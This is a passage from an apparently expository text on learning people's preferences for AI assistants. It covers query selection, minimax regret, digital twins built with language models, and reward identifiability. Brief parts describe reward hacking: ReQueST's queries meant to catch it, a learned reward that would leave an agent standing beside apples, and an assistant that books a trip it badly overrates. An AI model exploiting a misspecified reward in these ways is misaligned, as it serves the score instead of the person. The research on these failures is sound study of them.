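The method starts from a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from other women's answers, and repeats these steps:

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility, using the average utility of each outcome under the current distribution.
2. Estimate how much the woman would lose on average by following that strategy instead of the one that is best for her. Stop if the loss is below a chosen threshold.
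3. Otherwise, ask the standard gamble question with the highest value of information.
4. Revise the distribution in light of her answer and return to the first step.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on utility functions that earlier researchers had elicited from 51 pregnant women. They estimated the distribution from four fifths of the women and tested on the rest. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the method required an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the age assumed for the mother, and the utility loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the tighter threshold, it required 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the loss was 0.001 to 0.015.

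These averages include some bad recommendations. The largest loss was 0.28 under the looser threshold and 0.087 under the tighter one. A method that stops after three questions relies heavily on the new patient resembling earlier ones, so it works poorly for a woman with unusual preferences.

Chajewska and colleagues proved that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent under the distribution, the most valuable question about an outcome uses a probability at which two strategies tie. That probability needn't be near the woman's own indifference point. The first question was on average 0.41 away from it, and the average distance over twenty questions was 0.21. Choosing questions for their effect on the decision therefore also avoids many of the errors people make in a binary search.

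### Minimax regret

If the assistant has no data on people like Anna, it can use a rule proposed by Boutilier and colleagues that needs no probabilities. The assistant keeps every utility function that fits her answers and calculates the most she could lose by choosing each option if any of those functions could be hers. The option with the smallest worst-case loss is the *minimax regret* choice.

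Suppose the assistant knows only that flight A is worth between 0.5 and 0.7 to Anna, flight B between 0.4 and 0.9, and flight C between 0.3 and 0.6, and that the three values can vary independently. If it books A, she could lose up to 0.4, because A might be worth 0.5 and B 0.9. She could lose up to 0.3 if it books B and up to 0.6 if it books C, so it chooses B for now.

The assistant can reduce the possible loss by asking about B and its strongest rival, A, because these two flights determine it. B has the wider range, so the assistant asks whether B is worth more than 0.65, the middle of that range. If Anna says yes, the most she can lose by taking B is 0.05, and C is ruled out without any questions about it. If she says no, the assistant switches to A, and the most she can lose is 0.15.

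Boutilier and colleagues tested this strategy on a car rental problem with 150 utility parameters and 45 simulated users. The minimax regret started at about 18 per cent of the utility of the best car, fell to under 2 per cent after 80 questions, and was close to zero by 160. In a real estate problem, about 120 questions reduced it from 40 per cent to under 5 per cent. Always asking about the most uncertain parameter worked poorly, partly because some of the questions were about combinations that no actual product offered.

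Eighty questions for 150 parameters is about half a question per parameter, compared with ten gambles per weight in Anna's additive model. Chajewska and colleagues needed even fewer questions, but their task was easier because they chose among a few medical strategies and limited the average loss, while Boutilier and colleagues chose among a very large number of cars and limited the worst possible loss. The simulated users in the car study answered every question correctly.

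Both methods need fewer questions because they leave most of the utility function unknown, which limits how much the assistant can reuse what it has learned. If it stops as soon as it can choose between Friday's flights, it still hasn't learned how Anna values the other seventeen attributes, and it may need those values to assess a new ferry line. This is why Zilberstein and colleagues didn't restrict their questions to achievable policies.

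### Choosing the next question

When the assistant does want to learn the function itself, it can still choose its questions well. The usual method is *active query selection*:

1. Keep a set of candidate utility functions that fit the answers so far.
2. For each question it could ask, work out the answer that each candidate predicts.
3. Ask the question on which the candidates disagree most.
4. Remove the candidates that predicted the wrong answer, or give them less weight, and repeat.

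Suppose four candidates remain. Anna would pay 20 euros to avoid a change under two of them and 80 euros under the other two. Within each pair, she would pay 20 euros for a departure after eight under one candidate and 60 under the other. If the assistant asks whether she would pay 10 euros more for a direct flight, all four predict yes, so it learns nothing. If it asks whether she would pay 120 euros more for a flight that is both direct and after eight, only one predicts yes. If it asks whether she would pay 50 euros more for a direct flight, the candidates split evenly. One question about paying 40 euros more for a departure after eight then identifies the right candidate.

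Because Anna makes mistakes, the assistant shouldn't rule out a candidate after one wrong prediction. Instead, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of her actual answer if that candidate were correct, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two candidates start out equally likely, and her answer had a 0.9 chance under the first and a 0.1 chance under the second, the first is now nine times as likely as the second.

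Because Anna can make errors, an answer that is hard to predict isn't always informative. If two flights are nearly equal in value under every candidate, then every candidate predicts that she is about equally likely to choose either one, and her choice won't help to separate the candidates. A good question is one where different candidates strongly predict opposite answers. *Mutual information*, a standard measure of how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights, takes this into account.

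But candidates can have different weights and still lead to the same choices. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues object that selecting questions by mutual information favors questions about such differences. In one of their tests, a program learns what someone considers good writing from eleven features of Reddit comments, five of which are readability formulas. Since the scores from such formulas tend to rise and fall together, many ways of dividing the weight among them would rank the comments almost identically, and questions about the exact division are largely wasted.

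Their alternative is to choose questions whose answers would leave the remaining candidates as similar as possible in their effects. The designer decides what similar means. Two candidates might count as alike if they rank the same courses of events in the same order, or if they predict the same answers in the setting where the system will work. This matters most when the questions come from one setting and the decisions from another. In their three tests, a program learned from:

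- random data with fifteen features, ten of which were distributed differently in the setting where the reward function would apply;
- a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient, before transferring the result to a different arm;
- comments in a forum for veterinary questions, before transferring the result to a forum on philosophy.

The new method learned reward functions that transferred up to 85 per cent better than those learned with mutual information. A probabilistic model supplied all the answers, about 95 per cent of which agreed with the true reward function. The method requires the designer to have examples from the setting where the system will be used. The designer of an airline assistant can use next year's timetable, but no such examples exist for a system meant to manage Anna's affairs for decades.

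### Inventing the situations to ask about

Some questions that would distinguish between the candidates never come up in ordinary experience. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem. A train is heading down one track, and its driver can divert it to another. A consequentialist driver wants as few people as possible to be harmed, while a deontologist driver refuses to divert the train towards anyone, even to save more people.

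Suppose that in nearly every recorded case, one of the tracks is empty or the current track has fewer people on it than the other. The consequentialist and the deontologist drivers do the same thing in all of these cases, so a learner could collect thousands of judgements without finding out which driver it is learning from. A single invented case with five people on the current track and one on the other would distinguish them, because the consequentialist diverts the train and the deontologist doesn't.

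Reddy and colleagues designed ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization, to find such cases automatically. It first uses recorded behaviour to build a model of the environment, which predicts what each action will lead to. It then composes imagined courses of events and asks the user to label every step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. ReQueST looks for four kinds of imagined behaviour:

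- behaviour on which the networks disagree most, as in ordinary active query selection;
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to catch *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score by doing something the user doesn't want;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- behaviour as different as possible from anything the user has labelled already.

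The user continues until the predictions look right. An agent acts on the learned function only after that, using the same model of the environment to plan ahead.

The trolley problem was only an illustration. The experiments in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) used handwritten digits, a navigation task and a racing game, with simulated users. In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started training in the corner near the goal, so it rarely came across the trap, but in the test it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap, though the paper's charts show that it reached the goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of runs. Two comparison methods, which asked only about behaviour that occurred in the training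 environment, didn't learn about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

The navigation task also shows why ReQueST generates queries about behaviour with a high predicted reward. The first examples came from someone travelling up and to the right towards the goal, and the networks wrongly predicted an even higher reward for going past the goal in the same direction. ReQueST therefore generated queries about the far corner. The simulated user labelled it neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent could act on it.

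Invented cases helped most when the test environment differed from the training environment. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation systems in the environments where they had trained, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. It still helped in the racing game, even though training and test started from the same situations, because the other methods rarely showed the user a car leaving the road. But unless ReQueST was tightly constrained to be realistic, it produced images of the racing game that a person could not have interpreted or judged.

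*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with people. The agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so the system could learn to simulate it. Contractors then watched short simulated clips and drew a curve for each, showing how good the situation was at each moment. They drew 700 curves in ten hours.

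Depending on the size of the arena, training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error. All the falls in ReQueST's training happened while contractors were exploring the arena. The trial-and-error agent fell over 900 times before it learned not to. But it ended up eating all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average.

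The form of the answers made a large difference. When contractors used the three labels of the original ReQueST instead of curves, the agent barely collected one apple. Only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an apple disappearing, so the label "good" was too rare to teach the agent much. With curves, performance levelled off after about 250 clips. Ten hours of judgements were enough for this small task, but the simulator needed to ask the questions took sixteen times as much work.

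### When the model leaves something out

All these reductions in the number of questions depend on having a suitable function among the candidates. If none of the candidates is suitable, more answers can make the assistant confident in a wrong one.

Suppose Anna would pay 100 euros to avoid a propeller plane but doesn't mind leaving early. The twenty attributes the assistant uses to describe flights include departure before eight but not the type of plane. At her airport, 90 per cent of the early flights and 10 per cent of the later ones use propeller planes. When a question describes an early flight, she takes into account how likely it is to use a propeller plane, so she answers as if an early start cost her 100 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 80 euros.

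The assistant's estimate settles at 80 euros. Suppose its margin of error is 40 euros after 25 answers. If the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, it is 20 euros after 100 answers and 4 euros after 2,500. The true cost of an early start is zero, so as the margin shrinks, the range of values the assistant considers plausible gets further from the true one.

The mistake does little harm while the timetable stays the same, because avoiding early flights usually avoids propeller planes. But when the airline replaces its propeller planes with jets, the assistant keeps paying up to 80 euros extra for a later departure that Anna doesn't care about. If another airline introduces an afternoon propeller flight, the assistant will book it whenever it is even slightly cheaper.

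More questions of the same kind won't reveal that a feature is missing. Anna fills in the missing detail the same way each time, so her answers are consistent and the learned function predicts new ones well. The ten extra comparisons in the heart transplant study have this limitation, since they described every policy by the same six figures as the earlier questions. Ellis and colleagues' writing test couldn't detect an omission either, because each simulated person's true weights applied to the same features that the learner used. None of those eleven features records whether a comment is accurate, which a dog owner asking about a medicine may care about most.

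If the assistant shows Anna complete flight listings instead, she can see the type of plane, and she will accept one early flight and refuse another that the assistant cannot distinguish from it. These conflicting answers are a sign that something is wrong with the assistant's model, but a learner that allows for errors may treat them as carelessness and conclude that Anna is less reliable than it thought. A learner that allowed no errors would find that no candidate fitted her answers, which would at least reveal the problem.

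Choosing questions by disagreement doesn't help, because every candidate function gives the type of plane no weight, so the candidates never disagree about it. Minimax regret has the same problem. A regret of zero guarantees that the assistant has found the best option under every function it is considering, but those functions don't include Anna's. ReQueST does better where its networks learn from whole images, since they can use anything visible. But if a driver's judgement depended on whether the people on the track had ignored a warning, pictures of the track would not distinguish that driver from one who considered only the number of people.

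Rahtz and colleagues ran into a problem of this kind. They had asked contractors to base their curves on the distance to the nearest apple, with low values near danger. An agent that maximised the learned reward would have walked up to an apple and stood beside it, because nothing in the curves rewarded eating. The researchers added a bonus by hand whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. They could fix the problem this way because they already knew what the agent was supposed to do.

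## Language models as prior knowledge about what people want

Anna's assistant avoided early flights for the wrong reason because its designer left the type of plane off the list of attributes. A language model, a program trained to predict text, might have prevented this. Its training text includes many complaints about air travel, so it would probably list propeller planes if the designer asked what passengers care about. It could also estimate how many people mind them, and whether those people tend to dislike ferries too. These estimates form a *prior*, which is what the assistant believes about Anna's utility function before she answers any questions.

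Chajewska and colleagues built their prior from the utilities of other pregnant women, and Bose and colleagues built theirs from patterns across a population of users. Both needed data from people who had already faced similar questions. A language model can supply a rough prior on topics where nobody has collected such data.

### How a prior saves questions

Suppose the assistant has a list of 1,000 value profiles, each a complete utility function for travel. It knows that one of them is Anna's and considers them all equally likely. It asks a question that Anna would answer "yes" under half the profiles and "no" under the other half, so her answer leaves 500. If each further question splits the remaining profiles as evenly as possible, ten answers are enough to identify hers, because 2^10 is 1,024.

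The assistant can now rank all 1,048,576 possible trips. This took 220 questions when it assumed only that Anna's utility was additive. The smaller number is consistent with the counting bound, because the prior had ruled out every utility function that wasn't on the list, so her answers only had to identify which of the listed functions was hers. If she answers correctly nine times in ten, each answer gives about half a bit of information, and the assistant needs at least 19 questions, which is within her limit of twenty.

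Profiles are unlikely to be equally common. Suppose one fits half of all travellers and the other 999 share the other half equally. If a single question can pick out the common profile, the assistant asks it first. Half the travellers then need only one question, and the rest need up to eleven, one more than before. The average falls to about six, but an assistant that always stops after six questions will often be wrong about people with rare profiles. It will also be wrong about anyone whose utility function isn't on the list, as it was about Anna when none of the candidates took account of the type of plane.

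### Choosing questions, reading answers and predicting choices

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, used GPT-4, then a leading model, to both elicit and predict people's preferences, a method they call generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 received a short description of the task and the conversation so far, and generated the next question. Depending on the version, this was an open question, a yes-or-no question, or an example for the person to judge. People could reply in their own words. After five minutes, GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate the probability that the person would say yes to each of a set of new cases.

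The 388 participants each worked on one of three tasks: choosing articles to read, deciding when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and setting rules for valid email addresses. Each combination of task and method had 20 to 30 people. The questioning improved GPT-4's predictions on all three tasks, though for email addresses the gain was statistically significant only when GPT-4 invented examples. Questioning led to better predictions than a paragraph participants wrote about their own preferences in six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on the measure, and people found it no more demanding than writing the paragraph. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu", so people may not think of such exceptions until they see one.

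Li and colleagues also measured how much participants disagreed. If we know only what share of people say yes to a test case, one person's answer still carries 0.77 bits of information on average, out of a possible 1. A prior about single answers therefore does little to reduce the number of questions needed on these tasks. Most of the reduction has to come from links between answers. For example, a person who would excuse theft for a starving child would probably also excuse it for a hungry family.

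Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave the language model a smaller role. Their system, OPEN, recommends news articles and works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. A separate statistical model gives each feature an unknown weight. The weight is as likely to be negative as positive, and the range of plausible weights is wider for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
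3. The statistical model picks the comparison with the highest expected information, and GPT-4 puts it into ordinary language with examples.
4. The statistical model revises the weights after each answer and uses them to predict the reader's choices.

GPT-4's prior here concerns which features people differ on. It doesn't include a guess about whether this particular reader likes science.

About 40 people tried each version for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of real articles. Given the same questions and answers, the statistical model predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did, and it also picked better comparisons. But GPT-4's wording was essential, since people who had to interpret the raw lists of features did much worse. One person who answered GPT-4's open questions complained that the chatbot missed much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'."

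Later work found the same weakness in other models. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) had language models play Twenty Questions, with another model answering. When asked directly for guesses, the models were overconfident about a few possibilities and often proposed ones that earlier answers had ruled out. BED-LLM makes the model propose a varied list of candidates, discards any that conflict with an earlier answer, treats the rest as equally likely, and computes which question would be most informative. With GPT-4o, it identified 93 of 100 animals, compared with 45 when the model chose questions without this method. Removing only the check against earlier answers lowered the score to 25.

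The method also improved film recommendations after five multiple-choice questions, but the 200 "users" were language models following written profiles. A simulated user has exactly the tastes in its profile, and its answers come from a model much like the one asking. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to imitate a Bayesian questioner, so that they can choose questions without an outside program. The skill didn't carry over to tasks left out of training, which is a drawback for an assistant that has to handle tasks as different as flights and insurance.

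### Simulating a person from what they have said

If a language model can fill in the answers a person never gave, it should be possible to build a simulation of that person, called a *digital twin*. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an automated voice interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took surveys, played games for real money, and repeated the measures two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. The researchers put one participant's information into the prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

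The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview and withheld the answers they wanted to predict.

| Basis for the prediction | Agreement with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
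| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often report such results as a share of the person's own consistency. The best simulation scores 92 per cent on that scale, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75. Using information about the person therefore closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency.

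When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. About 24 minutes of conversation therefore gave roughly three quarters of the full interview's improvement over demographics. This supports the idea that a few answers can improve predictions a lot when the prior is good. But the prior doesn't have to come from a language model. A conventional statistical method, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, reached 72.6 per cent.

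But the interview and survey didn't improve predictions of what participants did in the games, such as how much money they shared with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey added, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Two hours of self-description helped the model predict what people would say about themselves and society, but not what they did when money was at stake, which matters more for an assistant that spends Anna's money.

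### The large tests of digital twins

A public dataset, Twin-2K-500, made it possible to test twins on a larger scale. It holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that in the first tests, twins built from this dataset matched 72 per cent of withheld answers, which is 88 per cent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. Those tests didn't compare the twins with simpler predictions.

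Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a certain article or apply for a certain job, and asked their twins the same questions. Most of the twins ran on GPT-4.1. Accuracy was measured as how close a twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the range of the answer scale.

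| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's own default) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding the 500 answers to demographics barely made the predictions more accurate, but it did raise the correlation, which measures whether the twins put people in the right order. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that has only the demographics might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but the twins correctly show who feels less in control. Even so, a correlation of 0.2 is weak, and Peng and colleagues got no higher than 0.232 in any setting, including when they tried GPT-5 and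 Gemini 3 Pro.

It isn't clear why the twins did so much worse than the simulations in the interview study. The two tests used different language models and measures, and they also differed in how far the new questions were from the old ones. The General Social Survey covers attitudes, as did much of the information that Park and colleagues gave the model, whereas the 19 studies used new materials and covered subjects from privacy to luxury goods. If this distance explains most of the gap, a prior helps least when the assistant has to generalise furthest from what Anna has told it.

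### Averages, answers and functions that are safe to optimise

Some successes of language models are in predicting groups. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that, with some real answers for calibration, models can give unbiased estimates for a population but still predict individuals poorly, because they can't distinguish between people with the same demographics. An airline could use such estimates to decide how many aisle seats to install, but they aren't enough for Anna's assistant to know which seat to book for her.

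Accurate predictions for individuals also don't guarantee accurate statistics for the group. Park and colleagues found that even their best simulations varied less than real people and exaggerated the correlations between attitudes. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), which tests simulations of a Dutch survey panel, therefore scores individual and group accuracy separately.

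Predicting Anna's next survey answer is closer to what her assistant needs, but it doesn't give the assistant a utility function it can safely maximise. Suppose there are 100 possible trips. The assistant has the right utility for 99 of them, the best of which is worth 0.8 to her. It values the last one, an overnight journey with four changes, at 0.9, but that trip is worth only 0.1 to her, less than any of the others. There are 4,950 pairs of trips, and the assistant predicts her choice correctly in the 4,851 that don't include the overnight journey. A test on random pairs would therefore show 98 per cent agreement, yet the assistant would book the overnight journey every time, with a regret of 0.7.

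The assistant can score well on the test and still make the bad booking because the test samples ordinary cases, while the assistant looks for the option with the highest estimate. The more options it can search, the more likely it is to find one that it badly overrates. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), existing benchmarks for digital twins mainly test how well the twins predict withheld responses or reproduce known patterns of behaviour. Neither kind of test would detect an error like the overnight journey. More fundamentally, predicting someone's choices, even perfectly, is different from knowing their values.

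### When the prior answers for the person

The main objection to using a language model this way is that the assistant may serve someone like Anna rather than Anna herself. If the prior is strong and she answers few questions, most of what the assistant appears to learn about her comes from the prior. She is least likely to notice this where the prior is most confident, because the assistant does not ask her about those preferences.

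A strong prior isn't a problem in itself, because enough evidence can reverse it unless it gives the person's actual preference no chance at all. Suppose the assistant starts with odds of 99 to 1 that Anna, who travels for work, would rather fly than take an equally fast train, but she actually prefers the train. If her errors are independent and each of her answers is nine times as likely if she prefers the train as if she prefers flying, the odds fall to 11 to 1 after one answer and 1.2 to 1 after two. After three, they are about 7 to 1 in favour of the train. Odds of 10,000 to 1 would take five answers to reverse.

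But language models don't reliably revise their predictions like this. Even with over 500 answers in the prompt, the twins in the 19 studies were closer to the model's default answers (an average distance of 0.175) than to the people they represented (0.252). Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They also showed knowledge that their human counterparts lacked and made fewer common reasoning errors. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) also found that twins built on two different models reasoned more deliberately than the people they copied. An assistant's better reasoning isn't evidence of what Anna wants, though she might be glad to have it.

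When simulations depart from the default, they can rely too heavily on group membership. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a person's political views explained about 10 per cent of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. Such a model would have difficulty representing a conservative with liberal views on the family.

The twins in the 19 studies were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Training on human feedback may be one cause of this gap. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) argues that such training makes it harder for models to simulate people who reject widely accepted values. On half of the questions tested, models produced claims agreeing with the survey question whatever demographic profile they received. The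 consequences can be serious in psychiatry, where a reply suited to most readers may be wrong for a patient whose disorder leads them to interpret it differently (*The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, 2025).

The newest results from the interview study weaken the objection. Given only demographics, the simulation matched the model's generic answers 75 per cent of the time and the person's actual answers 61 per cent. Adding the interview and survey changed these figures to 64 and 73 per cent. The gap in accuracy between education groups fell from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points. The gap between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2, about the same as the difference in how consistently those groups answer when asked twice. So a person's own account can override a model's generic answers, at least on survey questions. However, the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9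 points. These comparisons are also between groups, so they may not show how accurate the simulation is for a moderate graduate with a good income who has very unusual values.

Another reply is that the assistant can focus its questions on the ways Anna might be unusual. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, trained a small language model on the recorded answers of past respondents. They used it to choose which of 20 questions to ask each new respondent in order to predict that person's answers to five others. Their data included nearly 1,500 questions from American opinion polls. Choosing questions this way, rather than at random, helped most when predicting answers that fewer than 30 per cent of people give.

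This is good evidence that a prior can help reveal differences between people as well as hide them. But an answer shared by a quarter of the population isn't very rare, and the training data included many people's responses that contained it. Wang and colleagues didn't test people whose whole pattern of answers was unlike anyone else's. The model may have no candidate that fits such a person, in which case it can't identify which question would reveal the difference.

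An open question can help here because the assistant doesn't need to have thought of the answer. If it asks Anna what she would go out of her way to avoid when travelling, she may name an airport where she once had a panic attack, which no list of attributes would include. In the OPEN experiments, open questions worked far better than pairwise comparisons when GPT-4 made the predictions. The assistant still has to give Anna's reply enough weight to change its bookings, and a *value profile* might make that easier to check. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses a language model to summarise someone's past judgements as a written description of their values. These descriptions kept at least 70 per cent of the useful information in the judgements and held more than demographics did. Anna could read hers and see whether it mentions the airport.

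## What unlimited answers would still leave undetermined

Suppose Anna answers every question the assistant can think of, as many times as it asks. Several different utility or reward functions might still fit all her answers. Such a function is *identifiable* from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. An *invariance* is a change to the function that makes no difference to the data, such as adding the same constant to all of Anna's utilities.

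*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes which changes to a reward function would leave the data unchanged, for each of the main kinds of data used to learn reward functions. Two reward functions belong to the same group if they would produce exactly the same data. A learner with unlimited data can find the right group, but it can't tell which member is the true function. This is harmless if every member leads to the same decisions. If some lead to different decisions, the learner needs another kind of data.

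In their model, a person moves through a finite set of states. Each action leads to a next state, which may depend partly on chance, and the reward for the step can depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

### What each kind of data fixes

If Anna compares courses of events without error, her answers mainly reveal an order. They sometimes reveal more, because rewards add up over time. Suppose γ is 0.9 and she is indifferent between one day at the seaside and two quiet days at home. If a quiet day is worth 1, two are worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the day at the seaside is also worth 1.9. But in a world where she gets one reward and nothing afterwards, any positive number would fit her comparisons. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons determine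 the rewards up to scale in some environments. In others, they determine only the rewards' order and which ones are zero. An order isn't enough when actions have uncertain results, so the assistant couldn't tell from Anna's comparisons of five sure outcomes whether she would risk a missed connection.

Choices between lotteries supply the missing distances. If the lotteries are over whole courses of events, they fix the reward function up to its scale and *potential shaping*, apart from the rewards for steps that can never happen. Potential shaping uses a function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and changes the reward function *R*₁ into *R*₂ as follows:

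*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action and *s*′ is the next state. Each step adds the discounted potential of *s*′ and subtracts the potential of *s*.

If getting to the airport is worth nothing to Anna and the flight from there to her destination is worth 20, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the whole trip is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Giving the airport a potential of 10, and her home and destination a potential of zero, makes getting to the airport worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 and the flight worth 20 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 10. The trip is still worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, so Anna's choices between whole trips can't show whether she enjoys getting to the airport. This doesn't matter to an assistant that books trips for her, because potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in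 1999.

A Boltzmann-rational person reveals more than someone who never errs, because a learner can infer from how often they err how much more they value one option than another. If Anna chooses a step over nothing happening with probability *P*, the reward for that step is (1/β) log(*P*/(1 − *P*)). When β is 1 and she chooses the step 73 per cent of the time, its reward is about 1. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, a learner that knows β can calculate the exact reward for every possible step.

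Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 to Anna, and her odds of picking one over another equal the ratio of their values. She then picks the best over the middle at odds of 2 to 1, the middle over the worst at 2 to 1, and the best over the worst at 4 to 1. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational errors fits these odds perfectly by placing the middle outcome halfway between the other two, although its true value is only a third of the way from the worst to the best. If the choice is between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the worst, the learner picks the sure outcome, but Anna would prefer the gamble (0.44 against 0.4). The learner's model will keep fitting her answers however many sure outcomes she compares.

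A person's behaviour reveals less about their values than unlimited answers would. If Anna always acts optimally, her behaviour fits every reward function under which the same actions are best in each state. When she pays 60 euros extra for a direct flight, avoiding changing planes could be worth 61 euros to her or 6,000. Even this limited inference assumes that when several actions tie for best, she sometimes takes each of them. Without that assumption, a reward of zero for everything would fit any behaviour, because all actions would tie.

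Optimal behaviour is a more ambiguous source of information about values than almost any other that Skalse and colleagues compare, but it is enough for a learner that only needs to act optimally in the same environment. Most of the other sources are also enough for this, though error-free comparisons sometimes aren't.

### When circumstances change

An assistant that learned from last year's bookings has to book next year's trips, when delays may be more or less common. Suppose Anna often books a tight connection that she makes nine times out of ten. Making it is worth 10 to her and missing it is worth −40, so the booking is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5 on average. A function that gives 0 for making the connection and 50 for missing it has the same average, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5. Her decision to book depends only on the average, so the assistant can't tell from it which function is hers.

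Then the airport closes a runway, and passengers miss half of all tight connections. The booking is now worth −15 to Anna, but the wrong function assigns it a value of 25, so the assistant keeps booking it. Skalse and colleagues prove that an error of this kind can be as large as you like. For any action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the old and new environments, and any average value you choose, some reward function fits all the behaviour in the old environment and gives the action that value in the new one.

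The theorem covers every source of data that depends only on the expected values of actions, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour. It requires that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to. A designer can avoid the problem by making the reward depend only on the current state and the action, but then has to assume that Anna's values fit this restriction.

A simple question would also avoid this problem. If the assistant asks Anna whether she would rather make the connection or miss it, her answer rules out the function that assigns 50 to missing it. Her answer compares the two outcomes directly, whereas her decision to book depends on both together.

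Two kinds of data can also fill each other's gaps. Suppose Anna rates her prospects at each stage of a trip, and separately rates trips after they are over. Only the ratings of finished trips show how the value divides between making and missing the connection, and only the ratings of her prospects show how it divides between the airport and the flight. Skalse and colleagues prove that when each of two sources settles something the other leaves open, a learner with both is left with less ambiguity than either source leaves alone.

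They add that, in a single environment, most sources of information leave much the same things undetermined, so varying the environment may help more than varying the source. Amin and Singh gained information this way by rearranging their mazes.

A learner can also make decisions without resolving the remaining ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much performance an application can lose because several reward functions fit the data. They then choose the option that does best under the least favourable of those functions, much as the minimax regret rule does. Their algorithm is for cases where the learner must decide which of two ways of behaving is better. This caution is useful only if the data have already ruled out most of the alternative reward functions.

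### A complete record of what a person would do

All these results assume that the learner knows how a person's values turn into choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) points out that any method of learning from choices has to interpret how people make them. Even the simplest interpretation, that every choice perfectly reflects a preference, is an assumption.

Christiano's easy goal inference problem removes every other obstacle by giving the learner unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must produce an acceptable approximation of what the person wants, in any form. Because hearing a question is an observation and answering it is an action, the table includes Anna's answer to every question, in every wording and order.

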